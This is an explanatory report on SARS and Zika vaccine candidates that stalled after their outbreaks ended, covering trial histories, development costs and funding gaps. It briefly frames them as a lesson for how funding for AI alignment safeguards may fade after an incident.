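# Vaccine programs abandoned after SARS and Zika, and what they imply for AI alignment preparedness

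## What were SARS and Zika, and what does a vaccine need before it can be used?

SARS and Zika are viral diseases that each caused an international outbreak, SARS in 2002–2003 and Zika in 2015–2016. Both outbreaks receded before any regulator had approved a vaccine. *Estimating the cost of vaccine development against epidemic infectious diseases* (Gouglas, Thanh Le and colleagues, 2018) found no licensed human vaccine for either disease. *Zika virus vaccines and monoclonal antibodies* (Zika Expert Workgroup, 2025) reported that Zika still had none, and in its May 2026 *Zika epidemiology update*, the World Health Organization (WHO) was still calling for vaccines to be developed. The COVID-19 vaccines target a coronavirus related to, but different from, the one that causes SARS.

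People who work on AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend, study these cases because safeguards against rare AI failures may face the same problem. Money and attention rise after an alarming incident and can fall once it is contained, and SARS and Zika provide two decades of evidence about what then happens to unfinished countermeasures.

### The two outbreaks

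Severe acute respiratory syndrome (SARS) is caused by a coronavirus that probably reached people from live animals sold in Guangdong province, in southern China. *Severe Acute Respiratory Syndrome* (Cassels, 2012), an overview from the US National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases (NIAID), names horseshoe bats as the likely natural host and palm civets as the link to humans. The virus spread mainly through large respiratory droplets at close range, so it affected families and hospital staff most. WHO's *Summary of probable SARS cases* (2015) lists 8,096 probable cases and 774 deaths, a fatality rate of 9.6 percent. Health workers made up 1,706 of the cases, about one in five.

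The first known SARS patient fell ill in November 2002, and WHO declared the outbreak over in July 2003. Isolating patients and controlling infection in hospitals had stopped it without a vaccine or a specific drug. A few scattered infections followed, including four in laboratories and two linked to a restaurant in southern China. No one has reported a case since April 29, 2004.

Zika had a longer history than SARS, and its outbreak ended more slowly. Mosquitoes spread the virus, chiefly the two *Aedes* species that also carry dengue. The vaccine company Valneva dates the first reported outbreaks to 1952, in Africa, Asia and later the Pacific. The virus reached the Americas in 2015 and infected millions of people, including an estimated 1.5 million in Brazil (Pease, 2026, *Is Zika still a threat in 2026?*). Most had a mild illness or none. The serious harm was to children whose mothers caught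 the virus during pregnancy. Some of these children had microcephaly, an abnormally small head and brain. Zika can also trigger Guillain–Barré syndrome, in which the immune system attacks the nerves.

WHO declared a public health emergency of international concern in February 2016, after doctors in Brazil reported a cluster of microcephaly and other neurological disorders. It ended the emergency that November as cases declined, and moved to a long-term program. *Demonstrating vaccine effectiveness during a waning epidemic* (Vannice, Cassetti et al., 2019) cites a US estimate that about one in seven infants born to mothers with laboratory evidence of infection had a Zika-associated birth defect, a developmental abnormality possibly due to the virus, or both.

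SARS disappeared from humans, though a similar virus survives in animals. Zika still circulates, at much lower rates than in 2016, and WHO counts 97 countries and territories with current or past local transmission. A SARS vaccine would therefore protect people only if the disease returned, which may never happen. A Zika vaccine would have some use now, though the cases it could prevent are spread thinly over a large part of the world.

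### From antigen to approval

A vaccine exposes the immune system to a piece or a harmless form of a pathogen, so that the body can recognize the real one later. Developers start by choosing the antigen, which is the piece the immune system learns to recognize. For SARS, many teams chose the spike protein, which the virus uses to attach to lung cells. Antibodies that bind the spike can keep the virus out of those cells. A poorly chosen antigen can fail to protect people, and it can also harm them. Cassels mentions animal studies suggesting that SARS vaccines containing a different viral protein, the N protein, might make a later infection worse.

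Developers then test the candidate vaccine, which no regulator has yet approved, in cell cultures and animals. The most informative animal experiment is the challenge study, in which researchers vaccinate animals, deliberately infect them, and measure how much the virus multiplies. A good result means that protection is possible in principle, but people may not respond as mice or monkeys do. For Zika, a vaccine that protects an adult animal also may not protect a human fetus.

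Before anyone can receive a dose, the developer has to manufacture the vaccine consistently and show that each batch matches the last. A process that yields enough for a small trial may not yield millions of doses. In *The complexity and cost of vaccine manufacturing*, Plotkin, Robinson and colleagues (2017) estimate that this work takes more than $50 million and 80 person-years for a typical vaccine.

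Human trials have three phases. Phase 1 looks for safety problems in a small group, usually 20 to 80 volunteers according to *COVID‐19 in early 2023*, a review of that pandemic's virus and vaccines. Phase 2 enrolls a few hundred people to determine the dose and schedule, largely by measuring antibodies and other immune responses. Phase 3 is normally an efficacy trial, which compares how many vaccinated and unvaccinated participants fall ill. This works only where the disease is circulating, because if nobody falls ill, the trial can't show whether the vaccine prevents disease.

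Developers of vaccines for outbreak diseases can complete phase 2a, the earlier part of phase 2, at any time. Phase 2b and phase 3 measure protection on a larger scale, and Gouglas and colleagues call such studies "almost impossible" without an ongoing epidemic. They therefore treat a candidate that has finished phase 2a as the minimum level of preparedness for a disease.

The last step is approval, in which a regulator such as the US Food and Drug Administration reviews the evidence on safety, quality and efficacy together. Regulators also have ways to approve vaccines that cannot go through an ordinary efficacy trial. Some of these use a surrogate endpoint, a measurement such as an antibody level, in place of observed protection.

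### Time and cost

Two sets of estimates cover most of this path. *Developing new health technologies for neglected diseases* (Young, Bekele and colleagues, 2018) uses a model called Portfolio-to-Impact, which assigns each phase a typical cost, length and chance of success. Its assumptions are based on the history of more than 25,000 products and on interviews with developers and funders. Gouglas and colleagues collected costs from developers of epidemic vaccines, but only through the end of phase 2a. Costs in the table are for a single candidate that passes, in millions of US dollars.

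| Stage | What a pass means | Years | Chance of passing | Cost, Young and colleagues | Cost, Gouglas and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preclinical | Immune response and protection in animals | 3.3–3.4 | 41% | 6.7–16.6 | 7.9–26.3 |
| Phase 1 | No serious safety problem in a small group | 1.6–2.0 | 50–68% | 2.2–2.5 | 6.8–14.2 |
| Phase 2 | A workable dose and a good immune response | 2.2–3.7 | 22–46% | 13.2–13.9 | 16.8–28.0 (phase 2a) |
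| Phase 3 | Fewer vaccinated people fall ill | 2.3–3.5 | 64–71% | 201–223 | No estimate |

The years and chances come from the Portfolio-to-Impact model. Its ranges run between "simple" vaccines, which use technology that regulators have approved before, and "complex" ones. *Analysis of the health product pipeline for poverty-related and neglected diseases* (Bandara, Chapman and colleagues, 2020) still classed DNA and mRNA vaccines as complex. In the other range, the lower figures come from developers that had never licensed a vaccine and the higher ones from developers that had. The developers' phase 1 figures probably differ from the model's partly because they include manufacturing, which the model leaves out.

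Together, the phases take 9.5 years for a simple vaccine and 12.5 for a complex one. The Zika emergency lasted about nine months. Developers can overlap phases when the need is great, and with COVID-19 they went from a viral genome to authorized vaccines in under a year. But *Towards the rapid and systematic assessment of vaccine technologies*, a 2026 editorial, attributes that speed to decades of earlier investment and an emergency effort that may be hard to repeat.

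Phase 3, the stage that needs an outbreak, accounts for roughly nine-tenths of the model's total cost. The phase 3 estimate is uncertain. An earlier version of the model, in *Funding global health product R&D*, put that phase at $111 million to $133 million, not much more than half the later estimate.

The average cost also depends on the chance of failure. The developer of a simple candidate about to enter phase 1 will spend $2.2 million on that phase, another $13.2 million if the candidate passes it (a 68 percent chance), and a further $201 million if it also passes phase 2 (a 31 percent chance of passing both). The average cost is about $74 million for a 22 percent chance of a vaccine ready to submit for approval. *Pipeline analysis of a vaccine candidate portfolio for diseases of poverty* gives the same average cost and probability for Zika in the portfolio of the European Vaccine Initiative,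 a nonprofit developer.

Gouglas and colleagues estimated how failures affect the cost of vaccine preparedness. They combined 138 cost entries from developers and a funder's records with published success rates, and ran a simulation 10,000 times. Taking one candidate from preclinical work through phase 2a costs $31 million to $68 million if nothing goes wrong. With failures included, getting at least one candidate that far requires starting preclinical work on 11 to 21 candidates and spending $319 million to $469 million. These estimates are less precise than they look, because developers reported their own costs and only 64 of the 414 organizations surveyed replied.

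In their estimates, the cost of restarting a vaccine program depends heavily on how far it got before it stopped. Reaching the end of phase 2a would cost about $149 million to $158 million for Zika, because eight candidates were already in phase 1 and one in phase 2. For SARS, it would cost the full $319 million to $469 million. Fourteen years after the SARS outbreak, the survey found six candidates, all preclinical, and the authors judged that too few to count on even one succeeding.

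The minimum cost across all 11 diseases in the study was $2.8 billion to $3.7 billion. *Development of vaccines at the time of COVID-19* misreads that total as the cost of one epidemic vaccine, which it puts at about $3 billion. For taking a single vaccine all the way to market, King, Groves and Weller (2024), in *The role of correlates of protection in overcoming barriers to vaccine development*, give at least $500 million and 10 to 15 years, and the 2026 editorial gives more than $800 million and 10 years. Plotkin and colleagues had cited $200 million to $500 million. These estimates differ in what they count, so the cost can be stated only roughly, as a few hundred million dollars and possibly much more.

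### Who pays

Vaccine funding comes in two forms. Push funding pays for development as it happens, through grants and contracts. Pull funding is a promise to buy or reward a finished product, so the developer carries the cost and risk until then.

Push funding from governments and charities pays for most early work on outbreak vaccines. NIAID, for example, pays for laboratory research and runs early trials itself. The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI), an international fund set up in 2016, took on funding development from late preclinical work to the end of phase 2a. In the United States, the Biomedical Advanced Research and Development Authority (BARDA) pays companies for late-stage development. Otherwise, the money for phase 3 and a factory usually comes from a pharmaceutical company that expects to earn it back from sales.

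A measles vaccine has customers every year because children are always being born. An outbreak vaccine has hardly any customers until an outbreak starts, and they may then be countries that cannot pay in advance. *Impact of Vaccines* lists this problem alongside the chance that nobody will ever need the product. Governments can buy vaccines to stockpile, but a company cannot assume that they will. Even a profitable vaccine has to compete for staff and capital with more profitable products. Wellcome (2021), the British health charity, called this opportunity cost the "most pivotal challenge" in vaccine development for major infectious threats, and gave cancer drugs as an example of what companies choose instead.

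A vaccine can be valuable even if it lacks buyers. Ogbuoji, Schäferhoff and colleagues (2024) modeled the costs and benefits of nine groups of vaccines against emerging diseases in *Health and economic benefits of improving efficiencies in product development*. In their model, only the Zika vaccines would save health systems more than they cost. They also counted 110 vaccine candidates for emerging diseases, 73 of them preclinical and three that had reached phase 3. If investment continued as usual, they expected six of the nine groups to have no successful vaccine by 2044.

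### Four meanings of "abandoned"

Writers on SARS and Zika often say that developers abandoned the vaccines. The word can cover four quite different endings:

- The sponsor cancels the program, because of a poor result or a better use for the money, and does not plan to resume it.
- The sponsor pauses it at a restart point, a documented stage from which work can resume quickly, with the data, materials and manufacturing instructions in order.
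- The program goes unfunded. Nobody decides to end it, but the next grant or contract never arrives and the team moves on to other work.
- The trials finish without an efficacy result, because too few participants caught the disease to show whether the vaccine protected anyone.

Outsiders often cannot tell which of these has happened. Gouglas and colleagues found 262 candidates for the 11 diseases they studied in published literature and trial registries, then asked the developers about them. They got no answer for 104, about 40 percent. Another 44 were terminated, on hold for technical reasons, or impossible to confirm as active. The remaining 114 were active, not yet started, or on hold for lack of money or other nontechnical reasons, and the study counted all of these as part of the pipeline. Bandara and colleagues, who counted products for neglected diseases, left out any that a developer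 had put on hold indefinitely. A vaccine on hold indefinitely for lack of money could therefore be included by the first method but not the second.

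## What happened to the SARS vaccine candidates after 2003?

Two SARS vaccines reached human trials, one in China and one in the United States. In total, 34 volunteers received one of them, though some later accounts claim that nobody ever tested a SARS vaccine in people. Neither vaccine went on to phase 2. NIAID registered two more phase 1 trials and withdrew both before anyone enrolled.

Many other candidates stopped earlier. In December 2004, China's Ministry of Science and Technology counted at least ten SARS vaccines in development. It expected four from Canada and the United States to enter trials by the end of the year, and others from Austria and France in 2005 (*Chinese SARS vaccine passes first safety test*, 2004). Of these, only a DNA vaccine from NIAID is known to have reached volunteers. Two years after the outbreak, Parry wrote in *From SARS to Avian Flu* that no SARS vaccine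 was likely to reach the market soon and that public attention had moved to H5N1 bird flu.

| Candidate | Type | Furthest stage | Ending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sinovac | Inactivated whole virus | Phase 1, 36 volunteers | No phase 2 followed |
| NIAID, manufactured by Vical | DNA encoding the spike protein | Phase 1, 10 volunteers | Paused until "a medical need arises" |
| NIAID, unnamed manufacturer | Inactivated whole virus | Phase 1 planned for 72 people | Withdrawn with nobody enrolled |
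| Protein Sciences, under a NIAID contract | Spike protein made in insect cells | Phase 1 planned for 84 people | Withdrawn with nobody enrolled |
| Canadian universities | Several types | Animal studies | No human trial |
| Baylor and Texas Children's | Receptor-binding domain of the spike | Manufactured by 2016 | No money for human trials |

### The two vaccines that people received

Sinovac, a Beijing company, worked with the Chinese Academy of Medical Sciences to make an inactivated vaccine candidate, which contained whole virus killed with a chemical so that it could no longer infect anyone. The phase 1 trial began on May 22, 2004, ten months after WHO declared the outbreak over. According to Outsourcing-Pharma's *SARS vaccine starts human trials* (2004), 24 of the 36 volunteers were to receive the vaccine and 12 a placebo, in two injections four weeks apart. Half of the vaccinated group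 was to receive twice the dose given to the other half.

Two weeks after the second injection, every vaccinated volunteer had antibodies against SARS. Two weeks later, everyone in the low-dose group still had them, as did 91.1 percent of the high-dose group, which must mean 11 of 12 people (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2007, *Safety and immunogenicity from a phase I trial*). Side effects were mild and passed within three days, according to the review *Potential Rapid Diagnostics, Vaccine and Therapeutics for 2019 Novel Coronavirus (2019-nCoV)*.

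The antibody levels were less impressive. *Comparison and Analysis of Neutralizing Antibody Levels in Serum* reports that the average titer, a measure of how far blood can be diluted and still block the virus, peaked at about 31 in both groups. People who had recovered from SARS averaged 61 in the same laboratory's tests. Doubling the dose made no difference, and the levels were already falling two weeks after the peak. Sinovac's Yin Weidong announced that the trials had shown the vaccine to be "safe and effective", but the evidence for safety came from just 24 people. The trials had not shown that the vaccine was effective, because nobody knew what antibody level would protect a person and none of the volunteers had been exposed to the virus.

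NIAID's candidate was a DNA vaccine, a newer type. It delivers a small ring of genetic code, which the recipient's own cells use to make a viral protein, in this case the spike. NIAID's Vaccine Research Center designed the vaccine, the San Diego company Vical manufactured it, and the trial opened in December 2004, 19 months after scientists published the virus's genetic sequence. Ten healthy adults enrolled, all knowing they would get the vaccine, and nine completed the three monthly doses. Cassels dates the trial's completion to December 2005, but the Vaccine Research Center's *SARS Vaccine Development* gives May 2006.

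The volunteers tolerated the vaccine well. In *A SARS DNA Vaccine Induces Neutralizing Antibody and Cellular Immune Responses*, Martin, Louder and colleagues (2008) found neutralizing antibodies, which stop a virus from entering cells, in everyone who had received all three doses. All ten volunteers also had responses from the T cells that coordinate an immune attack, and about 20 percent had responses from the T cells that kill infected cells. The antibody test used a pseudovirus, a harmless virus that carries the SARS spike. In that test, 80 percent of participants had responded at the peak and 60 percent were still positive at 32 weeks, but *Comparison and Analysis of Neutralizing Antibody Levels in Serum* reports that a second kind of neutralization test detected no neutralizing antibodies.

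After the trial, NIAID transferred the vaccine's trial application to Vical. The company announced in *SARS Vaccine Achieves Neutralizing Responses in First U.S. Human Trial* (2008) that it was ready to advance the vaccine quickly if SARS returned. Of all the SARS programs, this one came closest to stopping at a restart point, because one organization held the human data, the manufacturing experience and the regulatory file. But the program had no committed funding, and Vical listed future funding among the things that might not materialize. Any restart also depended on one small company's continued interest, and in 2019, a few months before COVID-19 appeared, Vical merged with Brickell Biotech, which developed skin treatments.

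### Two trials that enrolled nobody

In 2003 NIAID also signed contracts for inactivated SARS vaccines and for one made from the spike protein alone. Both approaches got as far as a registered phase 1 trial.

The first was to test an inactivated vaccine in 72 adults at Baylor College of Medicine in Houston. NIAID registered it in September 2007, according to trials.co's *SARS Coronavirus Vaccine (SARS-CoV)*. By then the reason for making a vaccine had changed. NIAID called another epidemic unlikely and justified the work mainly by the risk that terrorists might release the virus, according to its description reproduced in ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *SARS Coronavirus Vaccine (SARS-CoV)*. The trial is listed as withdrawn, with no participants. NIAID didn't name the manufacturer or give a reason for withdrawing the trial.

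Protein Sciences, an American company that grows vaccine proteins in insect cells, made the spike vaccine. It produced clinical-grade doses with and without alum, an aluminum salt that strengthens the immune response. The application to begin human testing went to the regulator in mid-2011, eight years after the contract. NIAID planned to give 84 adults two injections of vaccine or placebo at sites in Iowa City, St. Louis and Cincinnati, and to follow them for two years. In 2012, Cassels still described this trial as planned.

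The planned phase 1 trial of a recombinant SARS spike protein vaccine never ran. ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Phase I Dose Escalation SARS-CoV Recombinant S Protein, With and Without Adjuvant* lists it as withdrawn with no participants and gives no reason. NIAID last checked the entry in April 2012 and last updated it in February 2013, according to Syfrah (2011), another copy of the registry. The registration has probably misled some later writers. The review *Vaccines against Coronaviruses* names spike protein vaccines among those that reached phase 1, although the only such trial on record had no volunteers.

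Canada's effort stopped earlier still, at animal studies. The SARS Accelerated Vaccine Initiative, which the government of British Columbia funded during the outbreak, developed several types of vaccine in parallel so that one failure would not delay the rest. Outsourcing-Pharma reported in May 2004 that three vaccines from Canadian universities, probably the initiative's, were due to start human trials that year. *Immunization with SARS Coronavirus Vaccines Leads to Pulmonary Immunopathology* (Tseng, Sbrana and colleagues, 2012) cites human trials of only two SARS vaccines, one whole-virus and one DNA. Aventis, Baxter and Chiron also had candidates in 2004, but none of these appears among the trials cited.

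### The Baylor vaccine

Work on the best-known SARS vaccine candidate began after work on most of the others had stopped. Its antigen was the receptor-binding domain, the part of the spike that attaches to ACE2, a protein on the surface of lung cells. *SARS Vaccine Development* (2005) had argued for this choice when safety was the main concern about inactivated vaccines. Many of the antibodies that block infection target the domain, and using it alone avoids any harmful reaction that the rest of the virus might provoke. Researchers at the New York Blood Center made the domain in several types of cell and found that it gave mice high levels of neutralizing antibodies.

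Peter Hotez and Maria Elena Bottazzi, who run a vaccine center at Baylor College of Medicine and Texas Children's Hospital, worked to turn the idea into a usable product. NIAID gave them a grant of about $6 million. They worked with the Walter Reed Army Institute of Research and the Galveston National Laboratory, and used the same general technology as the licensed hepatitis B and HPV vaccines. At Galveston, the candidate protected laboratory animals from SARS infection. By 2016 the team had manufactured it and needed money for a phase 1 trial.

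Hotez's team could attract neither public nor private money for trials of its SARS vaccine. Hotez described the search for funding to a House of Representatives committee on March 5, 2020, as COVID-19 was beginning to spread in the United States. By the time manufacturing was complete, according to *Beyond Coronaviruses* (Hotez, 2020), "there was no longer interest in SARS as a public health threat." Companies did not want a vaccine whose best use was in a stockpile.

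Hotez also told the committee that "potentially we could have a vaccine ready to go now". He meant if someone had paid for the trials in earlier years. In March 2020, the team had a manufactured vaccine with good results in animals. It had not begun phase 1 trials in humans, so it was less advanced than the Sinovac and NIAID vaccines had been 15 years before.

Hotez was also generous in estimating what the money would have achieved. He told the committee that "a few million dollars" for trials and a stockpile might have saved $10 billion to $100 billion, a return of 10,000 to 100,000 to one. Those ratios require an investment of only $1 million, but the cost estimates in the previous section put phases 1 and 2 alone at about $15 million to $42 million for one candidate, before any stockpile. The return could still have been enormous, but only if the vaccine worked against a virus that was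 unknown when the money was needed. Hotez was applying for grants to adapt the vaccine at the time, but *SARS treatments could help with the new coronavirus. Why were they shelved?* (Mukherjee, 2020) gives the same reason he did for stopping the work, and applies it to both Baylor's vaccine and one from the French company Sanofi.

### Did safety worries stop the vaccines?

Safety concerns, along with lost interest, may help explain why the SARS vaccine candidates were abandoned. From the start, researchers feared that a SARS vaccine could make a later infection worse, as had happened with some earlier vaccines. In the 1960s, infants were given an inactivated vaccine against respiratory syncytial virus, a common cause of lung infections in babies. When they caught the virus, they became sicker than unvaccinated infants, and two died. Some vaccines against animal coronaviruses had caused similar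 problems.

Animal experiments with SARS vaccines gave the fear some support. Ferrets and monkeys given an inactivated vaccine developed unusual lung inflammation when researchers infected them. Tseng and colleagues then compared four candidates in mice: two inactivated whole-virus vaccines, a spike protein made in insect cells, and virus-like particles, which are empty shells built from viral proteins. The mice received two injections four weeks apart. Four weeks after the second, the researchers put live SARS virus into their noses and examined their lungs two days later.

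All four vaccines produced neutralizing antibodies and reduced the amount of virus. But the lungs of vaccinated mice contained eosinophils, white blood cells typical of allergic reactions. In the first experiment, eosinophils made up about 1 to 3 percent of the cells in the inflamed tissue, compared with none in mice that had received no SARS vaccine. An earlier study of the virus-like particles had found 13 to 22 percent. Tseng and colleagues concluded that the vaccines had made the mice hypersensitive to parts of the virus, and they urged caution about giving a SARS vaccine to people.

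The same experiment also gives reasons not to overstate the danger. Every infected mouse had some lung damage, vaccinated or not. Mice given the spike vaccine or the inactivated vaccine scored lower on the researchers' overall damage scale than unvaccinated mice, though the type of damage was different. Because the researchers killed the mice after two days, they could not see whether the allergic reaction would have made the animals sicker.

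The N protein was not the only cause, so developers could not solve the problem just by leaving it out. The spike vaccine contained none and still drew in eosinophils, although fewer than the inactivated vaccine did.

Other animals showed no such effect. Qin, Shi and colleagues (2005), in *Immunogenicity and protective efficacy in monkeys of purified inactivated Vero-cell SARS vaccine*, gave rhesus monkeys small doses of an inactivated vaccine so that they would have only low levels of antibody when infected. The researchers expected any worsening of the disease to show under those conditions, and they saw none. Separately, BioWorld reported in early 2005 that scientists at NIAID and a Swiss institute had found that antibodies against early SARS strains could help some other strains enter cells. Gary Nabel, who led that work and whose center was running the DNA vaccine trial, did not take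 the finding as a reason to stop. He told BioWorld that the wise course was to be prepared in case SARS returned.

There is no record of a sponsor dropping a SARS vaccine because of these findings. Vical was waiting for a medical need, and Hotez blamed a lack of interest from funders. Cassels, of NIAID, listed worsened disease as an unsolved scientific problem, but attributed the difficulties of commercial development to cost, time and uncertain demand. Later reviewers give similar explanations. *Vaccines against Coronaviruses* reports that funding expired once the virus had disappeared, and *The Current and Future State of Vaccines, Antivirals and Gene Therapies* says the DNA vaccine had no follow-up, "likely" because the outbreak had ended.

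It is harder to judge whether the mouse study led to the withdrawal of the other two trials. Robert Atmar and Robert Couch, who co-wrote the study, worked at Baylor College of Medicine, where NIAID had planned to test the inactivated vaccine. The study also included a spike protein vaccine of the kind Protein Sciences made. It was published in April 2012, the same month NIAID last checked the registry entry for that company's trial. The people deciding on these trials probably considered the results, but the timing does not prove that the results led to the withdrawals, since by then there had been no SARS cases for eight years.

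Safety worries probably delayed some candidates and steered developers toward others. Baylor's team listed a lower risk of making the disease worse among their vaccine's advantages, but still could not pay for a trial. A phase 1 trial could not settle whether a vaccine worsens SARS, because the volunteers would never catch it, so any sponsor would have had to pay for more animal studies first, for a product with no obvious buyer.

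### From the SARS vaccine to Corbevax

When COVID-19 appeared, the Baylor team tested whether their stored SARS vaccine might work against the new virus, while also starting on a new vaccine made from the receptor-binding domain of the new virus's spike. The second project succeeded. The team produced the protein in yeast, a cheap method that many manufacturers already knew, and licensed it to Biological E, a vaccine company in Hyderabad, India, which developed it into Corbevax.

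India's regulator authorized Corbevax for emergency use on December 28, 2021. The government had reserved 300 million doses that June, and in March 2022 it began offering the vaccine to children aged 12 to 14, in two injections four weeks apart. Each injection contains 25 micrograms of the protein, along with alum and a second ingredient that boosts the immune response. In its main trial, Biological E compared antibody levels with those from the AstraZeneca vaccine instead of counting infections. It could do this only because other companies' efficacy trials had already shown that such antibodies correlated with protection.

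Corbevax, a COVID-19 vaccine, built on the antigen design, yeast process and team experience from the SARS work. The stored SARS vaccine itself never entered use.

### Would a finished SARS vaccine have helped against COVID-19?

Hotez's claim combines two possibilities, that a SARS vaccine might have protected people against COVID-19 directly and that a completed SARS program might have let its developers make a COVID-19 vaccine sooner.

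His argument for direct protection was that the two viruses were about 80 percent similar and attached to the same receptor. But their receptor-binding domains, where similarity would have mattered most for his vaccine, match at only about three-quarters of their amino acids. A better guide is whether antibodies against one virus can stop the other, which is called cross-neutralization. Researchers tested this early in the pandemic and got mixed results.

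*Structure, Function, and Antigenicity of the SARS-CoV-2 Spike Glycoprotein* (Walls, Park and colleagues, 2020) reports that blood plasma from four mice immunized with the SARS spike blocked about 90 percent of cell entry by a pseudovirus carrying the COVID-19 spike. *Cross-reactive Antibody Response between SARS-CoV-2 and SARS-CoV Infections* (Lv, Wu and colleagues, 2020) reports that antibodies from patients who had caught one of the two viruses often bound to the other virus's spike but rarely neutralized that virus in tests with live virus.

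The results from patients are probably the better guide to what a SARS vaccine would have done, because they come from people and the live virus. The NIAID trial had already shown that a vaccine can do well in a pseudovirus test and fail in another test. Sinovac's volunteers had only half the antibody levels of recovered SARS patients, so their protection against a different virus would probably have been weak. Baylor's vaccine might have done better, but nobody had measured its effect in people. A SARS vaccine might still have given some protection against severe illness, since T cells can recognize parts of a virus that antibodies miss. If so, a stockpile might have been worth offering to health workers in early 2020. Doctors would first have had to consider whether a partly matched vaccine could worsen the disease, a long-standing fear about SARS vaccines.

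The evidence that SARS research gave COVID-19 vaccine developers a head start is stronger but uneven. Sinovac's SARS program had stopped after phase 1, but it evidently still helped the company develop a COVID-19 vaccine. Sinovac killed the whole virus with the same chemical it had used for SARS, and began human trials in April 2020. WHO listed the vaccine for emergency use in June 2021, and it became one of the most widely used in the world.

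Sanofi had a similar advantage but did much less with it. When it bought Protein Sciences in 2017, it acquired the insect-cell method behind the withdrawn SARS trial. The US Department of Health and Human Services' *Order for Supplies or Services* (2020), dated February 14, was for two research lots of a COVID-19 vaccine from Protein Sciences. The first results came from a trial with 439 participants. A single dose produced no more neutralizing antibody than a placebo, and responses overall were lower than expected, according to the Alliance for Pandemic Preparedness' *Safety and Immunogenicity of SARS-CoV-2 Recombinant Protein Vaccine Formulations in Healthy Adults* (2021). European regulators did not approve a Sanofi COVID-19 vaccine until November 2022.

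Earlier work on a different coronavirus gave Inovio, an American company, a head start on a COVID-19 vaccine. In 2019 it had completed a phase 1 trial of a DNA vaccine against Middle East respiratory syndrome (MERS). According to *Vaccines for COVID-19*, it used the same approach against COVID-19 and had a phase 1 trial under way in 2020. Inovio's COVID-19 vaccine never won approval.

The first COVID-19 vaccines that American regulators authorized came from Pfizer with BioNTech and from Moderna, in December 2020, a year before Corbevax. None of these companies had a shelved SARS vaccine, but they relied on earlier coronavirus research, some of it by people who had worked on SARS vaccines. Barney Graham, the senior author of NIAID's SARS DNA trial, helped design the spike protein in Moderna's vaccine. NIAID had kept his group working on coronaviruses and other viruses throughout the years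 its SARS candidate sat unused.

A finished SARS vaccine would therefore probably not have prevented the pandemic. With no SARS patients to study, trials could have established its safety and dose but not whether it protected anyone, and in 2020 it would still have needed testing against COVID-19. Paying for those trials in 2016 might have made something like Corbevax available some months earlier, because the team would already have had human safety data, a chosen dose and a manufacturer. That benefit is much smaller than the one Hotez described to Congress, but with thousands of people dying each day, even a few months would have been worth far more than the trials cost.

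## What happened to the Zika vaccine candidates after 2016?

Zika vaccines got much further than SARS vaccines had. Developers started more than 40 candidates, took at least a dozen into human trials, and enrolled more than 3,000 people in the two largest trials. No candidate is known to have reached phase 3. The French drug company Sanofi publicly ended its program in 2017, after BARDA cut its contract. Few of the other programs ended so clearly, and most slowed down over several years.

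### The surge of 2016 and 2017

In March 2016, a month after WHO declared the emergency, outside experts advised the agency to make a Zika vaccine a priority. Zika is a flavivirus, like the viruses that cause yellow fever, Japanese encephalitis and dengue. Doctors already used vaccines against several flaviviruses, so some companies could adapt a production process they already ran.

Vannice and colleagues, reporting on a meeting that WHO and the US National Institutes of Health held in March 2018, counted more than 40 Zika vaccine candidates. Nine were in early clinical development, and two of those had entered phase 2. The phase 2 count may be too high. *Zika vaccines and therapeutics*, a review from the same period, identifies the two as a DNA vaccine from NIAID and Moderna's mRNA vaccine, mRNA-1325. But Castanha and Marques (2020), in *A Glimmer of Hope*, list the Moderna trial as phase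 1 and count only the NIAID vaccine in phase 2.

Most of these vaccines entered trials when Zika cases were already falling. Countries in the Americas reported more than 132,000 cases in February 2016 and 2,550 in July 2018, though their reporting was incomplete. New trials kept opening, and Castanha and Marques listed 20 trials of 14 vaccines as of September 2020. The vaccines used five technologies: inactivated virus, weakened live virus, DNA, mRNA, and viral vectors, which are harmless viruses that carry Zika genes into the body's cells.

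NIAID held a workshop on the surviving candidates in early 2023, and Woodson and Morabito (2024) summarized it in *Continuing development of vaccines and monoclonal antibodies against Zika virus*. A more recent review, *Placental immunopathology and congenital transmission of Zika virus and Trypanosoma cruzi*, gives the later status of several candidates. The table combines these accounts with the companies' own records.

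| Sponsor and vaccine | Type | Furthest stage | Latest known position |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIAID, VRC5283 | DNA | Phase 2b, 2,338 participants | Ended early, with too few infections to measure protection |
| Moderna, mRNA-1893 | mRNA | Phase 2, 809 participants | No phase 2 results available |
| Takeda, TAK-426 | Inactivated virus | Phase 1, 271 participants | Phase 2 withdrawn with nobody enrolled |
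| US Army and NIAID, ZPIV | Inactivated virus | Phase 1, four trials | Still at phase 1; Sanofi left in 2017 |
| Valneva, VLA1601 | Inactivated virus | Phase 1, two trials | Waiting for outside funding |
| Janssen, Ad26.ZIKV.001 | Viral vector | Phase 1 | Trial complete by 2020; later history unclear |
| University of Oxford, ChAdOx1 Zika | Viral vector | Phase 1 | In trials in 2020; later history unclear |
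| Inovio and GeneOne, GLS-5700 | DNA | Phase 1, two trials | Trials complete by 2020; later history unclear |
| NIAID, rZIKV/D4Δ30-713 | Weakened live virus | Phase 1 | Probably too weak to protect well |

### How Sanofi's program ended

Sanofi started with two Zika vaccines: a live-virus vaccine and an inactivated whole-virus vaccine from the US military's Walter Reed Army Institute of Research. In July 2016 Sanofi agreed to take the Army's vaccine into phase 2, according to CIDRAP's *Sanofi halts work on Zika vaccine amid federal funding cuts*.

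That September, BARDA awarded Sanofi $43.2 million for manufacturing and phase 2 development. BioSpace's *Sanofi Pasteur Nabs $43 Million U.S. Funding to Speed Up Zika Vaccine* reported that the contract also included an option of up to $130.45 million for phase 3, which Sanofi could receive only if the vaccine met its milestones and BARDA had more money available. Sanofi planned to begin phase 2 in the first half of 2018.

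Sanofi suspended work on its live vaccine in late 2016. Jon Heinrichs, who led the company's Zika work, told Loftus in *Sanofi Stops Work on Two Zika Vaccines* that the live vaccine would have taken many years and that Sanofi wanted to concentrate on the Army's. The company did not disclose the suspension until September 2017. By then its only Zika project was a vaccine that belonged to the Army and depended on BARDA's money.

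BARDA withdrew most of that money on August 17, 2017. It told Sanofi that it had reviewed all its Zika projects and would pursue fewer goals. It would "de-scope" the contract, meaning it would no longer pay to develop the vaccine through clinical trials. It would still support a study in Colombia, Honduras, Mexico and Puerto Rico that aimed to enroll 2,400 volunteers and work out how to define and diagnose a Zika case, and any later vaccine trial could use the results. BARDA would also pay to bring the vaccine to a point where development could restart if the epidemic returned.

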